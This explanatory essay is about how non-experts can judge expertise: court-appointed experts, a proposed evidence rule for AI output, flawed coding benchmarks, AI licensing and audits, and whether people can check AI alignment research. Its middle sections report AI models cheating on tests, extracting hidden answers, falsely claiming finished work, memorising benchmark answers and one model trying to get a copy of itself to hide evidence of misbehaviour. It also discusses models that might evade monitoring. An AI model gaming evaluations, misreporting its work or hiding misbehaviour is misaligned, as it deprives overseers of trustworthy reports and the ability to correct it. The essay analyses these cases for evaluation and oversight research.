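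3. Such a person can't assess the science, and so relies on credentials, reputation, manner and whether the testimony seems logical.
4. These cues often fail to separate the experts. Both may have excellent credentials, and it may take scientific knowledge to decide whose are more relevant.
5. Therefore the choice is often arbitrary, even when it happens to be right.

Brewer concludes that whoever decides such a case should have both legal authority and scientific training.

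The argument is strongest in step 4, partly because of how lawyers choose witnesses. Suppose that 95 of 100 specialists think a drug is safe and 5 think it is dangerous. If each side calls one specialist, the jury sees a tie. Jurors would do better to pick a specialist at random, since they would get one from the majority 95% of the time. If the court drew three at random, the chance of getting at least two from the minority would be about 0.6%. The jury would then know which view most specialists held, though that view could still be wrong.

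Federal judges can appoint experts themselves, much as Hand wanted. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of lawsuits over whether silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. They reported in 1998 that they had found no good evidence of a link. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine came to a similar conclusion the following year, which gave laypeople another reason to trust the panel's work.

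Judges rarely use this power. In a 1993 survey by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, only about a fifth of federal judges had ever appointed an expert. Many preferred to leave the evidence to the two sides. Court-appointed experts wouldn't satisfy Brewer either, because a judge who relies on them still defers to people whose reasons he can't assess. But if the judge has good evidence that they are competent and neutral, deferring to them isn't arbitrary. Brewer seems to ask for more than a layperson needs, as Hardwig did when he called such reliance blind.

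Specialist courts come closer to what Brewer wants. At Germany's Federal Patent Court, judges with degrees in science or engineering sit alongside judges trained in law. This is practical because the court hears many similar cases and can assign them by field. But a murder trial might involve DNA, ballistics and psychiatry, and no judge is an expert in all three. Someone also has to choose the technical judges, and those judges are laypeople when a case falls outside their subject.

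Courts can also use the burden of proof to settle a tie, an option that a person hiring from a shortlist may not have. If neither expert is more convincing, the side with the burden loses. The court therefore doesn't have to guess which expert is right, though the result may still be wrong.

### Evidence from a machine

Lawyers can question a human expert about a mistake, but, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules points out, they can't cross-examine an AI process. Rule 702 covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party submits directly or through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a malpractice case in which a party offers an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a disease.

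The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence when no expert presents it. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The draft received more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

Many people thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. One lawyers' association feared that courts would start to question ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford experts to explain an AI system.

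People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which anyone had tried to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because the witness's finding covered only generative AI, and AI evidence also includes older tools such as facial recognition.

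On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and rewrote it for further study. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires a party to give the other side notice before using such evidence. The party would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof.

Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as a form of proof. These could work like the fingerprint study and show a judge how often the system was right on cases whose answers the testers already knew. A good score would be weaker evidence if the case in court was unlike the ones in the test.

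The definition remains a problem. Expert panels that spoke to the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project. For now, a federal judge who receives an AI system's conclusion without an expert must handle it under rules written for human witnesses and simpler machines.

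## What would count as a credential for an AI system?

A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a few roads near the test centre. The examiner never learns whether the candidate can drive in fog, in another town, or with children shouting in the back. People treat a licence as evidence that the driver can do all of these, and they are mostly right, because hardly anybody can handle the test route without having learned to drive in general. Written examinations work the same way. A student who solves eight problems in number theory could probably have solved most of the others the examiner might have set, and can surely do things too easy to test, such as counting the letters in a word.

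Examinations are useful because human abilities tend to go together, so an examiner can test a few and infer the rest. Abilities may be grouped differently in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2024, chatbots that could pass law examinations often told people that "strawberry" contains two r's. Newer models count the letters correctly, but no examiner would have thought to ask until somebody stumbled on the error, and there may be other gaps that nobody has found. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions research in which models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options, which would be very odd in a person who knew the answers.

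Some of the test questions may also have been in the model's training data. Developers train language models on a large share of the public internet, which includes many old examinations and their answers. A human candidate might get hold of one leaked paper, but couldn't memorise every paper ever set. Suppose a model can solve half of the new problems in some field, but 95% of those whose answers were in its training data. If 60% of the problems on a test were in that data, the model will score about 77%, the same as a model that can solve 77% of new problems and was trained on none of the test.

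A model can also pass a test by exploiting the marking. Developers often train models by rewarding them when an automatic test accepts their work, and this rewards any trick that gets the work accepted, even if the work is bad.

### Two faulty examinations

AI developers compare their models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually marked automatically. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and has to fix it. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released this benchmark in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out the bad ones.

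OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because the company's model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests accepted only one way of fixing the problem. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. Other tests checked for work outside the description, such as fixing three bugs when it covered only one.

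That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that wrote a sound fix for every problem might have scored only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, from which a layperson would have concluded that the best AI system failed at about a fifth of these programming jobs.

The audit also found evidence that scores were too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's model gave the correct change and its line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, in at least one case using details memorized from the software's release notes. Passing problems like these is better evidence of memory than of skill,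 so a score well above 84% would have been suspicious.

OpenAI told other developers to use a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which a layperson would naturally read as an enormous gain in ability. In July 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human judgement identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. OpenAI retracted its recommendation.

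Some of the broken tasks could still be passed. Only about 512 tasks, roughly 70%, were sound, so a score of 80.3%, or 587 passes, must include at least 75 or so passes on broken tasks. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Because these faults can raise or lower scores, a layperson can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

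Auditors also disagree about how bad the benchmark is. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%, based on an independent check of the whole set. The maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

OpenAI proposes that experienced programmers write new tasks specifically for testing models. Keeping those tasks private would make it harder for models to learn the answers, but it would also prevent outsiders from reading the questions and finding faults, as they did with the public benchmarks.

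### Eleven hours or seven weeks

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure what OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could do by giving it software tasks and estimating its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run.

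The model often broke the rules. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, and in another it submitted work designed to reveal the tests that would mark it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
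|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the test |

A layperson who saw only the lowest figure would think the model could manage about a day and a half of work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so progress might seem to have stalled. Someone who saw only the highest figure would think the model could take over projects lasting nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five working years.

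METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, but based this on the general trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Different scoring rules measure different things, so none would have removed the difficulty. If cheating counts as failure, a model may get no credit for a task it could have done honestly, like a student caught with notes who might have known the answer anyway. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can achieve by any available means. That might be useful to someone worried about hacking, but it would mislead someone who wants working software.

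An examination of competence also produced evidence about honesty. OpenAI told METR about incidents including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR added that it might worry more if it saw much less misbehaviour in later models, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So a clean record could come from an honest model or from one like Cotra's Schemer.

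### Can an AI system be an expert?

Even a perfect examination would not settle whether an AI system that passed it was an expert. Goldman's experts have many true beliefs, and it is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs at all. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that an expert must also understand the subject, and that AI systems don't. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at Ferrario's university, they conclude that such systems can have only a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts.

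Ferrario and colleagues think that a person who has learned to use an AI system well can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. This is plausible for a radiologist who uses software to read scans, but less so for someone who knows no mathematics and relies on a system to do it, because they would have little to add.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald is more willing to grant AI systems authority. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) explains that Hauswald starts from how people defer, finds that they already defer to some things that have no beliefs or don't give testimony, and widens the idea of an *epistemic authority* to include AI systems. An epistemic authority is someone or something much better placed than you to know about a subject. Unlike expertise, this depends on who is asking, so a first-year mathematics student could be an authority for the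 hirer without being an expert.

Lange agrees with Hauswald, arguing that definitions of authority that require beliefs must be wrong because AI systems intuitively already serve as authorities. Dr Fox's audience would have called him an authority too, so the intuition needs evidence that the system really does know better, which Lange's definition requires.

Others object that skill isn't enough. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) draws on Collins and Evans to argue that becoming an expert also takes recognition from other people. But that would mean Ramanujan wasn't an expert in mathematics until Hardy wrote back to him. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think the comparison with human experts was only meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust. In their view, the same system might be both a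 scientific instrument and an expert.

Bell thinks redefining these words doesn't help much with the questions people need to answer, such as which of two AI systems to believe when they disagree. He would treat an AI system like a human informant, wherever the two are alike in the relevant ways, and see what follows. This seems a sensible policy for the hirer, but Ferrario's point about understanding still matters in practice. People who understand a subject can usually handle a kind of case they have never seen. If a system gets its answers in some other way, its score may predict its performance only on cases like those on the test.

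*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that nothing inside a generative system can test, withdraw or defend its claims. The danger is that people will accept fluent language in place of a real evaluation. The objection is weakest where something outside the system can test the claims, as Lean does for proofs.

Accountability is a separate worry. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) explains that philosophers of science largely think scientists must trust one another, and that trust is possible only between agents who have to answer for what they do. An opaque AI system doesn't fit this account. But a court can hold the company that sells the system accountable, and in the laboratory markets for credence goods, liability protected buyers better than any information they could get about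 the seller.

### How far to defer to a better judge

*Preemptionism* is the view that if a system really is a better judge than its user, its answer should replace the user's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski and Grundmann have defended this view for human authorities. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the user adds the answer to their other reasons.

Suppose a system is right about 90% of the yes-or-no questions in its field, the user is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If the user starts with even odds and weighs both opinions, the odds that the system is right are 13.5 to 1 when they agree and 6 to 1 when they disagree. So the user should accept the system's answer either way, and the two views differ only in how confident the user should be. They do not differ for the hirer, whose own mathematical opinions add no information. The dispute matters more to a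 doctor who has noticed something about a patient that nobody entered into the computer.

Lange would have people defer to a proven system by default, but hold back in some circumstances:

- The question is outside the area where someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably didn't consider.

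A layperson could often apply the condition about validation if the credential stated what it covered. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that authority is legitimate when people understand well enough what a technology can and can't do. It contrasts a chatbot with an AI-enabled washing machine, whose owner knows that it can't answer questions about tax law.

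### Is measured reliability enough?

People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, and some philosophers think people can rely on algorithms in the same way. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call their version *computational reliabilism* and apply it to computer simulations. They judge reliability by whether the program does what its designers intended and fits real data, whether its results hold when the assumptions change, how well similar methods have worked before, and how much the experts involved know.

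Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the idea to machine learning. He argues that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output only if the algorithm tends to produce true outputs, and he doesn't think a high score on a test is enough to establish this. The rival view instead requires that someone be able to show how the algorithm produced the output.

His example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs. The program scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a program separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. When they retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original program had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

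Durán argues that this still gives nobody a reason to believe a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the distance between someone's eyes. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West have suggested a simpler explanation for the score: the non-criminals in the published examples seem to be smiling slightly. Testing the program on more photographs from the same sources would not have exposed this.

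Durán therefore wants evidence of other kinds as well, such as whether the program makes proper use of established science and whether other researchers have tested it and repeated its results. He also warns that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. (The local doctors might sometimes have been wrong.)

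If Durán is right, a layperson can have good reason to trust a system that nobody fully understands. But only scientists can judge whether a program uses established science properly, so the layperson still needs someone to certify the program and a reason to trust that certifier, which is the same regress as with a doctorate.

### Licensing software as a doctor

Medicine already has an elaborate system of certifiers, and some people want to use it for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally clears medical software for a stated purpose, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans. That approach suits a product with one job better than a chatbot that will discuss any symptom. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman and colleagues asked whether it was time to license clinical AI more like the way states license clinicians. The Healthy Technology Act,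 introduced in Congress the same year, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved it.

After passing their exams, young doctors treat patients under supervision for years before they can practise independently. During that time, senior doctors can notice weaknesses that written exams would not have revealed. An AI system needs this stage even more than a doctor does, because its weaknesses are harder to predict.

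In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with a company called Doctronic, whose AI system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in every 500 renewals, there would be a 61% chance that those 250 contained no such mistake. Even a perfect result would therefore be weak evidence about rare errors, which matter when a system may handle many thousands of patients.

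Doctronic also reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. A match doesn't show that either plan was right, and treating urgent cases is a different job from renewing prescriptions. Under Lange's conditions, these would be reasons for caution.

The certifier in Utah was mainly a state AI policy office, which could relax the usual rules for the trial. The company supplied much of the early evidence. It also charged patients for renewals, which gave it some reason to approve them. A medical board would know more about patients than an AI office, but might know less about software.

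A licence for software also has to specify which software it covers. A doctor is still the same person after passing an examination, but a company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the product's name. If every major update required a new examination, companies might delay updates that would make the product safer. If updates required no new examination, the licence might soon describe a model that the product no longer uses.

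### Who audits the auditors?

Outside medicine, lawmakers have mostly proposed relying on auditors. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have used its model's certificate as a defence. The attorney general would have approved each organisation's plan for managing risk, and could have withdrawn the designation if the plan failed.

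The attorney general is a layperson in AI, much as the dean is in mathematics, and would have needed help to judge these plans. If developers can choose and pay their certifiers, the most lenient one may attract the most customers. The defence could also have weakened legal liability, so the certificates would have needed to be good enough to make up for it.

Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors. In its 2025 form, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. The register resembles Guerrero's database of experts. A layperson could use the register to check that an auditor exists, but would learn little about whether the auditor is any good, because enrolling isn't the same as passing an examination.

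Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but AI systems can change a great deal in a year. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Even allowing for the benchmark's broken tasks, an audit of the earliest models would have revealed little about the latest.

Evidence from another industry suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. AI audits could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An inspector can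 measure smoke again with the same instrument, but METR got three very different answers from a single set of results.

An honest auditor also needs to see the right evidence. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could use the finished model and a version it calls "railfree", read the model's raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish. METR had accepted the same terms when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

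METR says that OpenAI's review, which it understood to be a check for confidential material, didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. It thinks such arrangements are still worth trying, and that developers can reasonably ask to protect their secrets. A layperson should perhaps give more weight to unfavourable findings in such a report, since the company would have little reason to want them published.

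According to METR, testing a model before release can't show whether it has merely become better at evading the company's monitoring. Finding that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

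The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at each American nuclear power plant since the late 1970s, and they can go almost anywhere without warning. The commission chooses and employs them, collects fees from the plant's owners, and moves inspectors on after a few years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could have just as much access, but if the company chooses them, pays them and approves what they publish, they will depend on the company they are judging. A company that has only promised to host evaluators can also send them home, which a nuclear plant can't do with its inspectors.

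## Can people judge the work of an AI that knows more than they do?

Evaluators inside an AI company can watch its models all day, but they still have to understand what the models produce. This may be hardest in research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to have AI systems do much of this research, and Anthropic has since pursued a similar plan. A mistake here could be worse than wasting a salary on a bad mathematician, because a company that wrongly accepts an AI system's argument that a more powerful system is safe may never be able to correct the error.

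### The ignorant client

Wentworth, who argued that Louis XV's money couldn't buy him protection from smallpox, thinks the plan will fail because of the people, however good the AI is. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* he starts from a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. (On a flat sheet of paper, even three lines can't all be perpendicular to one another.)

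Wentworth thinks that anyone who asked an AI system to solve alignment would be in this client's position. They wouldn't know what to ask for, and they would misunderstand the answer. Worse, they might not notice that anything had gone wrong. Engineers usually improve a product by finding and fixing its faults, which they can't do if they don't notice the faults.

In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. An early model such as GPT-3 will just continue the text the way such text usually continues on the internet. A colleague looks inside the model and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The boss has mistaken evidence that the model isn't lying for evidence that its answer is reliable.

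Better design can prevent some mistakes like this. Wentworth recalls a story about a bomber whose pilots kept pulling up the wheels as they landed, because the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps looked the same. Engineers solved the problem by attaching a small rubber wheel to the wheel lever. But they had to know which mistake pilots were making, and the designer of a tool for judging alignment research would need to know which mistakes its users will make. Wentworth therefore mainly advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment. He thinks even partial knowledge would help. A boss who had considered how an AI system could go wrong without lying would have been more likely to question that answer.

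In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Jonathan Paulson replied that this argument proves too much. People constantly delegate mental work they couldn't do themselves, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Nobody could design a whole iPhone or airliner alone, yet companies make both. Paulson added that the people judging an AI system's ideas about alignment would be AI researchers and engineers, who already read other laboratories' papers, which could be wrong or even malicious.

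Wentworth answered that when non-experts delegate successfully, it is usually because the work is fairly standardised and other experts can tell when someone does it badly. Someone who buys a mortgage or a simple will doesn't need much original thought from the seller. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of which treatments should work. He expects worse results when a non-expert needs something new. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple program to track customers, and the program was slow and faulty.

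Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people don't need to know programming to see that a program is slow. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle still couldn't tell which programmers were competent, and his resources were limited. This suggests the uncle's problem was partly money, since a richer man could have hired five programmers and kept the best program without learning to judge programmers.

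The Longitude Act paid for results. The commenter DirectedEvolution argued that this method would let non-experts commission almost anything whose success they could recognise. For example, President Kennedy could have offered a reward for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket himself. But DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that nobody yet has a reliable way to recognise success in alignment.

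Paulson and Wentworth disagree partly because they imagine different clients. An AI researcher reading an AI system's work on alignment is more like a number theorist assessing a topologist than a non-expert hiring a mathematics professor, and can check a good deal of the work. A reviewer of Wentworth's post added that if people couldn't recognise good ideas they hadn't thought of, even a human who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone.

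In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. They think a solution would require an understanding of intelligence that scientists have barely begun to develop in seventy years, and that an AI system able to supply it would also be clever enough to deceive people. People would then have to detect deliberate traps as well as honest mistakes. If developers reject every plan in which they find a flaw, the system can offer increasingly complicated plans until they find no flaws in one, though it may still have some.

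Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that technical companies reliably listen to the right experts. In 2017 the US standards agency withdrew its advice that passwords should be short strings of mixed symbols, and the man who wrote it apologised. In 2025 many banks still required such passwords. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a bank's chief executive may not know whether to believe a well-informed outsider or an expensive consultant.

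The banks are a good example of the hirer's problem, but they don't show that nobody can judge the work, because security specialists had known the right answer for years. The argument about traps is more worrying, but it applies mainly to a system that solves the whole problem at once. People who favour delegation usually want to start with systems no better at alignment research than the best humans.

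### What kinds of research can people check?

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest work to judge improves a number, such as how often a model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people can repeat an experiment and test rival explanations of the result. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Another team can train a similar model and see whether the same thing happens.

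Carlsmith calls research *conceptual* if people must judge it by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy, without much help from experiments or formal proofs. An argument that a new AI system is safe is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to decide what the separate experiments show when taken together. Einstein's theory of relativity was highly original but wouldn't count as conceptual in this sense, since other people could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

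People have a good record of judging ordinary science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating the experimental part of alignment research. He is less optimistic about the conceptual part, because philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for generations. He hopes AI systems could first run a huge number of experiments, including some on how to check conceptual work.

He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Suppose a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were vastly more intelligent than the detective, he could invent it easily, and the same details would give the detective almost no reason to believe him. Similarly, a long and careful research paper is good evidence of effort and knowledge when a person wrote it, but much weaker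 evidence when it comes from an AI system that can write a hundred such papers in an afternoon.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a test of the easiest kind of work. They chose ten faults in AI models that public tests can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each fault, five AI researchers running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and started again. A separate test, hidden from the AI researchers, measured whether the improvement carried over to new cases. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden test.

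Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

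This supports Paulson and Carlsmith for work that a test can score. A manager could pick the best method from a list of scores without following the reasoning behind it. But the scores missed some things. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by AI researchers that reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. The monitor was the same model as the AI researchers, so it may have shared their blind spots. Another check tested whether the training had damaged the small models' other abilities, but a model could lose around 10 points and still pass. A manager who heard only that a method had passed would not know that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

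Open-ended research has no such scores. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing AI systems on it with problems that people have solved too recently for the systems to have learned the answers. The people who solved a problem would be better able than most to judge an AI's attempt, but their verdict wouldn't show whether someone who knew less could recognise bad work.

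When AI systems do new research, nobody will have studied the answer in advance. Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious mistakes could then go unnoticed even if the systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. Training a system to win reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. The system may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, it might test whether a model is secretly plotting and save the test in a file called "scheming_test", and the model could infer from the name that it is being tested.

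Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say that many of the mistakes current models make are still relatively easy to catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The researchers worry more about mistakes in combining evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that a new system is safe, but if all ten rely on the same assumption, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

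Even a small chance that papers share a false assumption can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a paper reaches a reassuring result 80% of the time if the system is safe and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each reassuring paper then doubles the odds that the system is safe, so ten independent ones would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. But if there is a 1% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them reassuring whether or not the system was safe, the odds fall to about 11.5 to 1. A reviewer who overlooked that chance could be far too confident, even after reading all ten papers and finding no mistakes.

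### Non-experts with an AI assistant

Methods of scalable oversight are supposed to help people judge work like this. Researchers can't test such a method directly on questions that nobody can answer, so they use questions that specialists can answer and the people in the experiment can't:

1. The researchers choose a task in some specialist field, such as medicine.
2. They give non-experts an AI system that knows more than they do but makes mistakes.
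3. The non-experts try to reach the right answer with the system's help, and without asking a specialist.
4. Specialists grade the answers.

If the non-experts do better with the system than either they or the system do alone, the method has helped. Cotra, who told the story of the eight-year-old heir, proposed this design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the specialists. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a very simple version in 2022, in which people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better on difficult multiple-choice questions than both the assistant and people who had no help.

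The specialists can sort good answers from bad ones, whereas the hirer couldn't sort the hundred applicants. With their grades, we can measure how often a non-expert using the method accepts good answers and how often they accept bad ones. The first rate divided by the second is the method's likelihood ratio. A non-expert could then use the method on new questions of the same kind without a specialist.

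Carlsmith suggests harder versions. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce them. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helped people find them. He doubts that any method would work for everyone. Even a huge team of casual online workers, listening to AI systems debate every point, would probably be unable to judge new work in string theory. He wonders whether string theorists might be just as unable to judge work far beyond their own.

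Sandwiching can't settle that question, because it needs specialists who know the answer. It also can't rule out that a system helps honestly in experiments but behaves differently when the answer matters.

### How debate is supposed to work

Many of these experiments have tested *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

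Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. The judge asks each system for the total of the first 512 and the total of the rest. If each system's two figures add up to the total it claimed, the systems must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to divide it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge settles the dispute by reading it.

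Most research doesn't divide so neatly. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, point out that some of the pieces will still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The pieces may also depend on one another, as the ten papers did. And a dishonest system might make what researchers call an *obfuscated argument*, which is so long and complicated that its opponent can detect that it is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

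### Do debates help people find the right answer?

Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates. Judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while two skilled human debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time. They were right 74% of the time in *consultancy*, where a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

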